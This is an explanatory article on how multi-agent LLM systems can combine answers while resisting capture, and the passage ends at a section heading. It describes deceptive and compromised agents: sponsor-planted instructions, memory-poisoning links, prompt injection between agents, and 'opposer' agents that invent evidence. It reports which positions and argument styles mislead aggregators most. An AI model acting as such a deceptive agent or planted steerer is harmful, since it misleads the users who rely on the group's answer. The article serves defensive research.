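# How groups of AI agents can combine their answers without being captured

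## What aggregation does and what it means to capture it

Aggregation turns the separate outputs of several AI agents into one answer. An agent here is a program built around a large language model that looks things up, reasons and reports back with some independence. Developers put several agents on one question so that one agent's mistake need not become the final decision. The aggregator is the agent, program or rule that merges their reports. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) describes a typical arrangement in which a manager agent splits the user's task into subtasks, sends each one to a group of agents, and applies an aggregation rule to the responses. The rule may summarize the responses, score them, select one or combine them in some other way.

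Suppose a company asks seven agents whether to buy backup software from supplier A or supplier B. Supplier B has secretly slipped two of the agents an instruction to recommend B. The other five judge the products on their merits, and three prefer A while two prefer B. A majority vote gives B the contract by four votes to three. If the company had asked only those five agents, A would have won by three to two.

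Companies already try this sort of thing. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant a lasting preference for the company's site or product in an AI assistant's memory. Many were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Microsoft counted attempts, not successes, and reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) describes a similar case in which a private instruction steers three of five AI travel agents toward a sponsored hotel that has too few rooms for the group. The other two agents notice the shortage but are outvoted.

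Capture means that a party controls the collective answer even though its share of the agents does not entitle it to. Supplier B steered two of the seven agents and thereby determined the decision. The tally alone would not reveal this, because the vote would also have been four to three if those two agents had sincerely preferred B. However, they would have voted for B no matter how bad its software was. They are compromised agents, which someone or something steers toward an outcome other than the best answer.

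Control comes in degrees. Supplier B won because the other five agents disagreed. If all five had preferred A, B would have lost five to two. A supplier that controlled the program counting the votes would have won however the agents voted.

Attackers may also want something other than capture. Wang and colleagues distinguish targeted attacks, which push the system toward an answer the attacker chose, from untargeted attacks, which aim only for a wrong answer. Sometimes the group never reaches a decision. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), language-model agents had to agree on a common value while some of them misbehaved, and when they failed, it was usually because they didn't reach any decision.

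### Where an attacker can get in

The obvious target is the agents' answers. Wang and colleagues list several ways to reach them. The system may include agents from outside suppliers, different organizations may run different agents, or an intruder may break into the machine that runs an honest one. An attacker who controls several agents can also have them coordinate their answers. The method Microsoft documented takes less effort than any of these, since it only requires a user to click a link.

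Whoever controls the aggregator can determine the result regardless of what the agents answer. A sponsor who can write one line into a summarizer's instructions may not need to influence any of the seven agents. In the arrangement Wang and colleagues describe, the manager agent also chooses the subtasks, picks the group that handles each one and decides when to stop, so a compromised manager would control most of what follows as well.

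Somebody decides which agents count, and influencing that decision can be enough to capture the result. Supplier B could register extra agents of its own, or strike two of A's supporters off the list, without corrupting any existing agent. Network engineers call it a Sybil attack when one party enters under many identities. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) describes a backup service for machines with different owners. It rules out Sybil attacks by assuming that a trusted authority controls who may enter and that identities are hard to obtain. Any guarantee of the form "safe if fewer than so many agents are bad" depends on a similar assumption, which may not hold for software agents because they are easy to copy.

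The wording of a question can greatly change the answer. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, told ten open-weight chat models that their travel site had a sponsorship agreement with certain airlines, then offered them a cheap flight and a sponsored one at roughly twice the price. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the figure fell to 1.0%, although the models, the flights and the sponsor's instruction stayed the same. The experiment tested only wording that helps the user, but if a group of agents is this sensitive to phrasing, anyone else who drafts the question could use the wording to steer the group's answer. Whoever draws up the list of options can also steer it, because even honest agents can't choose A if it isn't on the list.

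Finally, agents in many systems read one another's answers before they decide. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, warn that unreliable responses can contaminate agents that would otherwise have answered well. *The Consensus Trap* argues for more and earlier discussion. The two travel agents that spotted the room shortage had the decisive fact, but they could not pass it on through a vote on finished answers. Both points seem right. Discussion helps most when the other agents can check what they hear, as they can with a count of hotel rooms.

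### Mistaken, strategic and Byzantine agents

Theories of group decision rest on different assumptions about how badly members will behave, and a guarantee that holds under one assumption may be worth little under another.

The mildest assumption is that every agent is honest, meaning that it follows the procedure and reports what it believes, though it may be wrong. The Condorcet jury theorem, the classic argument for majority voting, makes this assumption, but *Minority Sentinel* (2026) points out that its guarantee fails once the voters' errors are no longer independent. Agents built on similar models may well share errors, in which case a majority can be wrong without any attack. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) represents such correlated errors as a hidden common bias that, when active, makes many agents give the same wrong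 answer.

Social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision, mostly assumes that agents are strategic. Strategic agents misreport their preferences only when doing so gets them an outcome they prefer. This makes them predictable, so a designer can try to write rules under which lying never helps them.

Byzantine fault tolerance, a branch of computer science, assumes much worse. A Byzantine agent may do anything, including lie, collude, fall silent, or tell different agents different things. The designer plans for the most damaging behavior possible, so the agent's motives do not matter. Under this assumption, a system can tolerate only a limited share of such agents, which in the classical results is a little under one third.

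Aiyer and colleagues argued that a network with many owners needs the last two assumptions together. Their model has altruistic nodes, which follow the protocol exactly, rational nodes, which deviate only when they gain by it, and Byzantine nodes. A purely Byzantine model would count every selfish node as faulty, so no limit on the number of faults would hold when all the owners can profit from selfishness. A model that covers only selfishness may fail when a single machine breaks. Aiyer and colleagues also classify colluding rational nodes as Byzantine, which shows how much the theory of strategic agents can depend on each agent acting alone.

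Supplier B's two agents do not fit neatly into this scheme. They look strategic because they have a fixed and simple goal, but they act for one principal and the goal did not originate with them. A defense that holds against Byzantine agents also covers these two, but a defense against strategic agents may not, for a reason that depends on the kind of question and is explained below. Usage also varies between authors. Lee and colleagues call an agent Byzantine even when it follows the protocol and merely errs, because the agents receiving its messages cannot tell error from malice. That is fair from the receiver's side, but the difference matters to a designer because an attacker can choose where and when to be wrong.

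### Measuring resistance

Statisticians measure how much bad data a procedure can tolerate by its breakdown point, the smallest fraction of the inputs that an attacker must replace to move the output arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather, in *The Breakdown Point*, trace the idea to Hampel's work of 1968 and 1971, and its finite-sample version to Donoho in 1982 and to Donoho and Huber in 1983.

Suppose the seven agents estimate a fair yearly price for the software, in thousands of dollars: 96, 98, 99, 100, 102, 103 and 109. The mean is 101 and the median, the fourth number in order, is 100. Now one agent changes its 109 to 809. The mean rises to 201, and a higher number would have raised it further. One agent in seven can move the mean by any amount, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/7.

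The median stays at 100 after the same lie. Three compromised agents cannot move it outside the range of the honest reports. If the agents that said 96, 98 and 99 all switch to a million, the fourth number in order is 109, which an honest agent reported. An attacker who controls four agents can set the median to any value, so its breakdown point is 4/7. For n reports, the breakdown point is 1/n for the mean and ⌊(n+1)/2⌋/n for the median, where the brackets mean rounding down. Some papers, including *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (Park, Kim and Wang, 2019), instead use the largest fraction that a rule survives, which here gives 0 for the mean and 3/7 for the median. The smallest fatal fraction is more convenient for groups of agents, because multiplying it by the size of the group gives the number that an attacker must control.

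Zuo (2018), in *Robustness of the deepest projection regression functional*, notes that the median has the best possible breakdown point among rules that shift along with their data (if every report rises by 10, so does the result). This is a strong reason to use the median, but attackers can still influence it. Two compromised agents can move the median from 100 to 103 by replacing the 96 and the 98 with huge numbers, which is enough for a supplier that wants to charge 103.

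"Arbitrarily far" also makes no sense for a vote between A and B, or for a probability, which must stay between 0 and 1. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) mentions that the definition needs adapting when the quantity lies in a bounded set. For votes, the natural substitute is a count of the agents that an attacker must control. That count depends on how the honest agents vote. Supplier B needed two agents because the other five had split three to two for A. If all the honest agents had preferred A, it would have needed four of the seven. The count is also only correct if the attacker controls those agents completely, which is often not the case. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, the share of trials in which a model went along with the sponsor ranged from 17% to 81% across the ten open-weight models, so a sponsor that can give only a soft instruction may have to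 reach more agents than the count suggests.

The remaining measure is how much a protection reduces accuracy when nobody attacks. Park and colleagues simulated independent, normally distributed errors and compared each rule's variance with that of the mean, which is the most precise of the three rules below when the data are clean. The middle row shows the Hodges–Lehmann estimator, which averages every pair of reports (including each report paired with itself) and then takes the median of those averages.

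| Rule, seven reports | Compromised agents needed to break it | Efficiency with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1.00 |
| Hodges–Lehmann | 3 | 0.92 |
| Median | 4 | 0.68 |

An efficiency of 0.68 means that the median of seven reports is about as precise as the mean of 4.75. If the company expects at most two compromised agents, the Hodges–Lehmann rule looks like the better choice, since two agents cannot break it and it gives up only about 8% of the efficiency. Real agents will not have neat, independent errors, so these figures are a better guide to the general pattern of the tradeoff than to its exact size.

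### Questions of fact and questions of preference

Most purchases involve both questions of fact, such as whether supplier B's software can restore the company's files overnight, and questions that are at least partly about preference, such as how much the company should pay for faster recovery. "Resisting manipulation" means something different for each kind of question.

A factual question has an answer that does not depend on what the agents report. A procedure resists manipulation if its output stays close to that answer when some of the reports are false, and researchers can test this by running the procedure on questions with known answers. For a preference question, the agents' wishes determine which outcomes are good. A procedure then resists manipulation if no agent can ever gain by misreporting its wishes, a property called strategyproofness.

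The seven numbers can also illustrate this if we treat them as the budgets that seven departments want. Under the mean, the result is 101, but the department that wants 109 can get exactly that by claiming to want 165. Under the median, the result is 100, and that department can't raise it by exaggerating.

Strategyproofness does little about supplier B, however. An agent that B has steered wants B to win, so it can vote honestly for B, and the rule counts B's two votes in full, as intended. A strategyproof rule protects a decision among members whose preferences deserve weight, but it isn't designed to filter out preferences that somebody planted. A procedure that discards extreme reports has the reverse problem, because it can discard legitimate ones. This loses some accuracy in a factual estimate, but in a preference question it may exclude the objection of the one department that would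 lose its data.

One rule can serve both purposes. *The Consensus Trap* cites a 2005 result by Conitzer and Sandholm that if voters see the truth through certain kinds of independent noise, several common voting rules pick the answer that makes the observed votes most likely. That guarantee doesn't cover a planted instruction, which is not noise of that kind. Experiments with language-model agents tend to use factual questions, which are easy to grade. Lee and colleagues and the *Auditing* paper both assume one true answer per question, so their results may not carry over to preference questions.

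### Five designs

Designers have five main procedures to choose from, and they can combine them.

- One agent reads what all the others wrote and composes the final answer; Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, observe that builders of one popular system of this type had taken every agent's cooperation for granted.
- In a vote, each agent submits a finished answer and the most frequent answer wins, a rule that AI researchers call majority voting even when the winner falls short of half.
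- Bayesian pooling uses an opinion pool, a formula that merges several probability estimates into one, and it can give agents different weights, whereas standard majority voting, as Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, point out, treats all answers equally.
- A blind round, in which every agent answers before seeing any other agent's answer, can come before discussion, as it does in the Delphi method of consulting human experts.
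- A lottery can pick a new aggregator for each decision, so that an attacker does not know in advance which agent to corrupt; Venice chose its doge by a relative of this method, which mixed five random draws with four secret votes.

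## One agent summarizes the rest

A summarizer is the easiest aggregator to build. A program sends the question to several agents, then puts their answers into a single prompt with the question and an instruction to combine them. A language model then writes the answer that the user sees. How much each agent counts depends on how the model interprets the text, not on a formula, so nobody can work out the result from the agents' answers in advance, as they could with a vote or a median.

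In 2024 Wang, Wang, Athiwaratkun and colleagues proposed a layered version of this procedure, called Mixture-of-Agents. As Wolf and colleagues describe it, the agents in the first layer answer the question on their own. Each agent in the second layer receives the question and all the first-layer answers, and uses them to write a better answer. Any later layers do the same, and a single aggregator writes the final response. Mixture-of-Agents beat GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, at a lower running cost. When Wolf and colleagues wrote their paper, four of the top ten entries on a public leaderboard for chat answers used some form of it.

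Apart from its own instructions, the aggregator's weak point is the text it reads. Unlike a median, a language model doesn't limit how far one report can move the result, so designers can't calculate how many bad agents it tolerates (its breakdown point) and have to find out by experiment. A report may also contain hidden instructions, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that these can redirect another agent that reads them, even when each agent has its own protection.

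### One deceptive agent among seven

Wolf and colleagues tested a system with three agents in the first layer, three in the second and one aggregator, which they write as 3-3-1. They used open-weight models from 2024, mainly WizardLM-2 8x22B, Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x22B. The first task was a set of 500 hard reading questions, each with four possible answers. The aggregator could not read the relevant passage, so it had to rely on the arguments of the other six agents, which could. The experimenters told the honest agents the right answer and asked them to argue for it without naming it.

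The study tested two kinds of deceptive agent. A promoter receives a wrong answer marked as correct and argues for it. An opposer also learns which answer to argue against, and may make up an explanation that does not fit the passage. Both are compromised agents, although the promoter does not know that its answer is wrong.

When all six lower agents had the whole passage, one deceiver in the second layer did limited damage. With Llama 3.1 70B as the aggregator, accuracy was 97.4% with honest agents, 96.4% with one promoter and 87.8% with one opposer.

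Splitting the passage so that each agent held only part of it made the system far more fragile. Mixtral scored 37.9% as a lone model without the passage, and 92.8% (97.2% in the appendix) as the aggregator of honest agents that each held one part. One opposer in the second layer, which ignored what the other agents had written, cut this to 44.3%. On about half of the questions, the aggregator chose the answer the opposer was arguing for. Llama 3.1 70B did better in the same position, but still dropped to 68.5%.

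Some of this loss could have come from missing information, since the opposer no longer reported honestly on its part of the passage. To check, Wolf and colleagues removed the opposer's answer. Accuracy with Mixtral rose back to 89.4%, so the deception itself caused most of the loss.

The experiment gave the honest agents an answer key, which real agents don't have, and didn't let the aggregator look anything up, although many real aggregators can. It is best read as a measurement of how a summarizer behaves when it has to rely entirely on what other agents tell it.

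The position of the deceivers also mattered. Wolf and colleagues placed three opposers in one layer and gave every lower agent the full passage. Accuracy was 64.2% with the opposers in the second layer, next to the aggregator, and 23.2% with them in the first layer, even though three honest agents that had the right answer stood between them and the aggregator. They explain that second-layer opposers read truthful answers first, which weakened their deception, while false first-layer answers spread upward through honest agents. When the second-layer opposers ignored the truthful answers, accuracy fell to 9.0%. A competent attacker would therefore want the positions closest to the aggregator, and a layer of honest agents above a dishonest one does not correct its output.

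Larger aggregators resisted opposers better on the reading questions. With one opposer and the full passage, accuracy was 71.8% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, 87.8% for the 70-billion version and 91.8% for the 405-billion version. But with six opposers, all three scored below 9%.

The second task used AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 everyday requests for which a judge model compares each answer with one from an early version of GPT-4. After a correction for answer length, Llama 3.1 70B alone won 38.1% of these comparisons, and the 3-3-1 system won 49.2%. When one second-layer agent, a Llama 3.1 405B, was deceptive, the system's win rate dropped to 37.9%, slightly below that of the single model. Larger aggregators helped little on this task. With Mixtral as the deceiver, the win rate fell by 6.2 points with the smallest aggregator and by 4.5 with each of the other two. The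 deceiver's strength mattered more, but the loss did not rise steadily with model size. It was 11.3 points with a deceptive Llama 405B, 7.0 with the 8B version, and 4.5 with Mixtral, which lies between them in size.

In one published example, a user asks what soil suits a cactus. The honest agents recommend soil that drains quickly, while the deceptive agent cites invented studies to claim that cacti prefer clay and silt. The aggregator calls the matter "a topic of ongoing debate" and suggests a mixture of both, although its instructions warned that some answers might be wrong. In another example, the user has 12 eggs, drops 2 and eats 5, and the deceptive agent argues that 5.8 eggs remain. The aggregator still answers 5, probably because it could do the subtraction itself but had no way to look up the cactus studies.

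### What persuades the agent that decides

Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, gave the summarizer a better chance by showing it the full question, which it could have answered alone. It also received an answer and a short justification from each of five peers, in random order. The experimenters secretly told some of the peers to argue for the same wrong option. They tested six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Qwen2.5, then repeated part of the experiment with o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model that works through a problem before it answers.

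One of their tests uses questions about people that invite a stereotyped answer. In one version the text contains the answer. In the other it doesn't, and the right response is "unknown". These are the deciding agent's scores on the questions about race and ethnicity, with GPT-4o playing the deceptive peers in every column:

| Deceptive peers out of five | GPT-4o, answer in text | o4-mini, answer in text | GPT-4o, "unknown" is right | o4-mini, "unknown" is right |
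|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.3% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| 2 | 97.5% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| 3 | 79.2% | 88.4% | 88.2% | 66.8% |
| 4 | 59.7% | 82.6% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| 5 | 51.6% | 71.7% | 23.7% | 27.8% |

Two deceptive peers have little effect, but a third does serious harm. Extra reasoning seems to protect a summarizer mainly when it has some evidence to reason about. It clearly helps when the text contains the answer. When the text doesn't, o4-mini does worse than GPT-4o against three deceptive peers and only slightly better against four or five.

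Fewer deceptive peers were enough to mislead weaker models. On gender questions with the answer in the text, Qwen2.5 14B fell from 83.4% with honest peers to 65.1% with two deceptive ones, even though the honest peers still outnumbered them. Gemma 3 12B scored zero on the "unknown" version when all five peers argued for the same wrong answer. GPT-4o also lost accuracy on hard science and engineering questions. It scored 46.8% alone, 53.8% with five honest peers, 41.2% when three of the five were deceptive and 19.5% when all five were.

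Ko and colleagues compare this to human conformity, as in Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people went along with a group that was plainly wrong. When Ko's team asked for reasons in a few cases, one deciding agent wrote that it had gone with the majority, although the text plainly supported the other answer. But the prompt asked the deciding agent to choose "based on the responses generated by other agents", so an agent that deferred to its peers was partly just following instructions. A prompt that told the agent to solve the problem first and consult the others afterwards might well produce better results.

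More capable deceivers were more persuasive on the stereotype questions. When Qwen2.5 7B made the final decision and three of its peers were deceptive, it scored 75.0% if the deceivers ran on the same model, 69.7% if they ran on Qwen2.5 14B and 67.0% if they ran on GPT-4o. On a set of difficult exam questions, however, the Qwen deceivers did slightly more damage, with a final score of 22.6% compared with 25.2% for GPT-4o. Ko and colleagues suggest that a model finds arguments from its own family more convincing. The difference is small, but such an effect would be a problem for companies that run every agent on the same model.

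Longer arguments also helped the attacker, though more on some questions than others. Ko and colleagues let a single deceptive peer write three paragraphs instead of one sentence, about 250 words instead of 50. This lowered Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy from 81.4% to 71.9% on gender questions with the answer in the text. Its accuracy barely fell on the "unknown" version and fell by less than two points in each group of exam questions. Adding appeals to expertise, logic or emotion didn't make the attack more effective against the 7B model, and sometimes made it less effective. These appeals lowered the 14B model's accuracy by up to seven points on the "unknown" questions, but not when the text contained the answer. Long arguments and claims of expertise take an attacker almost no effort, so a designer should at least give every agent the same word limit.

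The models in these two studies are well behind those of late 2026. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (November 2026) tested five aggregators from three laboratories. An attacker agent misled a worker agent, which then reported its conclusion to an aggregator that never saw the attack or the original source. The aggregators made no errors in 780 trials with an honest worker, but they gave the wrong answer in 94.7% to 98.0% of trials with a corrupted one, with little difference between the five.

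The paper concludes that the system's safety depends on the worker, not the aggregator. That holds for the chain it tested, where the aggregator had no second report to compare with the first, so almost any reader would have passed the error on. The result rules out the hope that a newer summarizer will detect a false report from its wording, but it doesn't show how such a summarizer would handle six honest reports and one false one.

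### Filtering out the deceiver

Wolf and colleagues also tried four defenses that don't require knowing which agent is deceptive. Each works on the three second-layer answers just before the aggregator uses them.

*Dropout & Vote*, which borrows from the Venetian election, runs the aggregator on all seven possible selections of the three answers and takes a majority vote over the results. Three selections contain only honest answers, three mix honest answers with the deceptive one, and one contains the deceptive answer alone. Suppose that the honest selections always give the right result, that the deceptive answer alone always gives the wrong one, and that the deception succeeds in each mixed selection independently with probability p. The vote then goes wrong only if the deception succeeds in all three mixed selections, so the chance of a right answer is 1 − p³, which is 7/8 when p is 1/2.

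*Dropout & Cluster* also runs the aggregator on all seven selections. It then represents the meaning of each result numerically, sorts the results into two groups by similarity, discards the smaller group and gives the rest to the aggregator for a final answer. *Cluster & Filter* needs less computation because it sorts only the three original answers this way and removes the one in the smaller group. *Cluster & Prompt* keeps all three answers and tells the aggregator which group each belongs to.

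The table shows how they did in the hardest case, with a split passage, Mixtral as the aggregator and one opposer. The last column gives the share of questions that the undefended system got wrong and the defended one got right.

| Defense | Accuracy | Wrong answers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | – |
| Cluster & Prompt | 55% | 33% |
| Dropout & Vote | 61% | 36% |
| Dropout & Cluster | 80% | 68% |
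| Cluster & Filter | 82% | 72% |

Dropout & Vote did much worse than the formula suggests. The formula treats the three mixed selections as independent attempts, but all of them put the same false argument in front of the same model, so an argument that works once will probably work again. Smaller selections also leave fewer honest answers to contradict it. Voting makes no sense for free-text answers to the everyday requests, so Wolf and colleagues could use only Dropout & Cluster and Cluster & Filter there. These raised the win rate from 37.9% to 50.1% and 50.2%, respectively, about the level of the honest system.

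Such results depend on having only one deceiver among the three agents that report to the aggregator. If two of them told similar lies, they would form the larger group, and the filter would throw out the honest answer. The deceivers in these tests also did not try to resemble the honest agents, though an attacker who knew about the filter presumably would.

### The honest agent that looks like a liar

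Cluster & Filter discards one agent's work even when all three are honest, because sorting three different answers into two groups always leaves one alone. This loss hardly shows in the experiment because the honest agents had the answer key, so any two of them could argue for the correct answer. Agents without an answer key may share only the question, so the remaining two may not make up for the discarded answer.

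Suppose six of the seven agents in the software example read supplier B's product pages, while the seventh finds an incident report about a customer who could not restore its files. The seventh agent's report will look very different from the others, and it's the one the company most needs to read. But a compromised agent working for supplier A could write the same report about an invented incident. A filter that only compares reports with each other can't tell the real report from the invented one.

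Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, point out that an honest specialist may be an outlier because it saw information that the others did not. They tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on questions that require several agents to combine different pieces of evidence. The agents passed their internal memory to a coordinator instead of relying on text alone. When they removed a specialist with essential evidence from 21 questions that the system had answered correctly, 10 of the answers changed. Fewer would surely have changed if all the agents had read the same documents.

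One deceiver does the most damage when the evidence is spread across agents, which is also when a filter is most likely to remove irreplaceable evidence. Cluster & Prompt is a possible compromise because it flags the unusual answer without deleting it, but it brought accuracy only to 55%, while deletion brought it to 82%.

It is better to check the unusual report against its source. In a small test in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, a verifier that required the reporting agent to quote the original record cut failures from 15 in 40 cases to 3 in 40. A verifier told only that the data might be unreliable failed in 1 in 40, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. In practice, quotation still looks preferable because it lets an honest agent prove that its unusual report is right, whereas general suspicion may lead the verifier to dismiss the report. Quotation works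 only if the verifier can open the original record and that record is sound.

### Views that disappear without an attacker

A summary has to leave things out, and the omissions may follow a pattern even when every agent is honest. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) examined this with human opinions. The researchers collected 1,000 written opinions from people in the United States on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. They also asked each person whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. Language models then summarized the opinions, and a separate model, trained on human ratings, scored how well each summary represented each person's opinion, from 0 to 1.

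Every summarizer scored lower for people who considered themselves in the minority. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. For comparison, the average quality scores of the 18 models in the main part of the study differed by only 0.07 from best to worst. A program also picked out people whose opinions had unusual content. They were largely different people from the self-described minority, and the average gaps for them were 0.03 and 0.04. Random groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002.

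The random groups rule out group size as the explanation, but the scoring model may still be worse at recognizing unusual opinions in a summary. Its scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.48, though this was better than the general-purpose models. A short summary of 1,000 opinions should also give a rare view less space than a common one. That may be fair for questions of preference, but it is riskier for questions of fact, because just one agent in a thousand may have found the incident report.

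The order of the inputs can matter as well. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarize 50 debates from the European Parliament, then tested how much of each speaker's contribution a reader could recover from the summary. The summaries generally represented speakers in the middle of a debate worst. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, left out many of these speakers completely, while GPT-5 showed the least bias. The opinion study found no meaningful effect of order, perhaps because its inputs were short comments and the summaries did not need to name anyone.

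Telling the model to give all speakers equal attention made no significant difference to this bias. Breaking the work into steps did help: the model first summarized each speech separately under fixed headings, such as the speaker's position and proposals, then combined the material under each heading, and finally wrote the overall summary. The same method should suit groups of agents, since it forces the summarizer to record something from every report before choosing what to keep. It would not stop a deceptive agent, because the summarizer would treat that agent's claims as carefully as everyone else's.

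### What a summarizer can do that a count cannot

The main reason to use a summarizer despite these weaknesses is that voting doesn't work for many kinds of answers. If seven agents each draft a migration plan for the company's backups, they will produce seven different plans, and each plan will get one vote. A summarizer can take the schedule from one plan and the cost estimate from another, and notice that a third omits the weekend staff.

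A summarizer can also respond to reasons. If it had read the reports of the two outvoted travel agents, it could have checked the number of hotel rooms and overruled the other three.

The experiments provide some evidence for this advantage. In some of those by Ko and colleagues, three of five peers push the same wrong answer, so a majority vote among the peers would always be wrong. GPT-4o, as the deciding agent, still answered 79.2% of the questions correctly when the answer was in the text and 88.2% when it wasn't. A weak summarizer may lose this advantage. When Qwen2.5 14B had to decide whether a request called for an external tool, three deceptive peers reduced its accuracy to 8.8%.

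The reading test by Wolf and colleagues favors a majority vote over a summarizer. The summarizer heard from two honest agents that knew the right answer and one opposer, and it had to judge their arguments without seeing the passage. It scored 44.3%. A majority vote of the three agents' answers would have been right whenever the two honest agents reported what they knew. A summarizer is therefore worth its risks mainly when it can inspect the evidence itself.

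## Voting on finished answers

When agents vote, the aggregator only has to count, so it has almost nothing to judge. Anyone with a copy of the ballots can repeat the count, so a dishonest counter is much easier to catch than a dishonest summarizer. But voting discards everything the agents wrote except their final answers.

### How often the majority is right

The usual argument for voting is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Every agent picks the correct answer with the same probability p, which is above one half, and the agents are right or wrong independently of one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, adding agents then makes the majority more reliable, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. For an odd number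 of agents n, that chance is

P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with k running from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here k is the number of agents that are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k agents out of n. If seven agents are each right 70% of the time, the probabilities that exactly four, five, six or seven of them are right are 22.7%, 31.8%, 24.7% and 8.2%. These add up to 87.4%, which is the probability that the majority is right.

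If two of the seven agents always vote for the same wrong answer, the right answer still needs four votes, all from the five honest agents. Exactly four of the five are right with probability 36.0%, and all five with probability 16.8%. The vote therefore succeeds only 52.8% of the time, which is less often than a single honest agent is right.

| Compromised agents out of seven | Honest agents right 70% of the time | Honest agents right 90% of the time |
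|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.4% | 99.7% |
| 1 | 74.4% | 98.4% |
| 2 | 52.8% | 91.9% |
| 3 | 24.0% | 65.6% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

Adding honest agents can dilute the two bad votes, but it takes a lot of them. With 17 agents, two of them compromised and the rest 70% accurate, the vote is right 86.9% of the time, still slightly less often than with seven honest agents. If the attacker's share stays constant as the group grows, the probability of a correct vote approaches 100% only when that share is below 1 − 1/(2p), where p is the accuracy of each honest agent. For p = 0.7 the limit is 2/7, the share supplier B controls in the software example, so a larger group with the same share would also do little better than a coin toss. Making the honest agents more accurate is itself a defense, because it raises the limit, which is 4/9 for p = 0.9.

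*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) measured how much voting helps when there is no attacker. Five copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered seven sets of questions. A single copy averaged 72%, the vote 76.9%, and the best of several debate procedures 73.8%. With Llama 3.1 8B, a single copy averaged 62.0%, the vote 72.4%, and the best debate procedure 69.9%.

Voting raised Qwen's accuracy from 81.4% to 99.0% in arithmetic, but only from 78.7% to 79.4% in professional medicine. Condorcet's formula predicts about 93% for medicine, but it assumes independent errors, and copies of one model tend to miss the same questions. In arithmetic, accuracy was higher than the roughly 95% the formula predicts, probably because wrong answers differ from one another, so the right answer can win with two votes out of five.

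With more than two options, the right answer can win without a majority. Choi and colleagues prove that it wins almost surely in a large enough group of independent agents if each agent is more likely to choose it than any other single answer. But the group may have to be very large. With four options, if each agent is 15 percentage points more likely to choose the right answer than the runner-up, their general guarantee requires at least 178 agents. They also derive a tighter guarantee for small groups.

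### The majority barrier

*The Consensus Trap* proves that a wide class of counting methods, however clever, can't survive when most of the agents are compromised. The class covers every rule, including those that involve chance, that uses only the final answers and treats both agents and answers alike. A rule treats agents alike if it doesn't matter who cast which ballot. It treats answers alike if swapping A and B on every ballot also swaps their chances of winning.

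The proof considers a situation that is kind to the voters, in which every honest agent gives the right answer and every compromised agent gives the same wrong one. A good rule should then meet two requirements:

- If fewer than half of the agents are compromised, it picks the right answer more than half the time.
- If the compromised agents have the smallest possible majority, it picks the right answer at least half the time.

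Suppose seven agents vote and A is the right answer. With three compromised agents, the vote is four for A and three for B, so the first requirement means the rule must pick A more than half the time. With four compromised agents, the vote is four for B and three for A. These are the same counts with A and B swapped, so the rule must pick B more than half the time. It therefore picks A less than half the time, which violates the second requirement. The argument works for a group of any size because the rule depends only on the counts.

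A rule outside this class can protect better against one kind of error. If the company already uses supplier A, it might require five votes out of seven to switch to B. Four compromised agents could not then force a switch to a worse product. But if B is better, three compromised agents can block the switch, because the four honest votes fall short. The rule still makes sense when a bad switch would do far more harm than a missed improvement. The company could also give a trusted agent extra votes, though an attacker would then know which agent to corrupt. The barrier also doesn't apply to procedures that use the agents' reasoning, such as the turn-taking method in the same paper.

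*The Consensus Trap* also reports how ordinary votes of five agents fared on multiple-choice algebra problems. The compromised agents' prompts expressed confidence in a particular wrong answer. These are the accuracies for four of the five models:

| Compromised agents out of five | Llama 3.3 70B | Mistral Small 3.1 | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 82.7% | 90.7% | 83.3% |
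| 2 | 77.8% | 74.7% | 88.3% | 85.2% |
| 3 | 11.1% | 26.5% | 66.7% | 77.3% |
| 4 | 3.7% | 11.7% | 62.3% | 65.6% |

Llama 3.3 70B loses 67 points when the third agent is compromised, a drop about as abrupt as the theory suggests. Qwen3-30B loses only 8, presumably because its agents often worked out the answer and ignored the hint. The barrier applies when a majority of agents fully obeys the attacker, and a hint doesn't always make them obey.

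### When agents want different things

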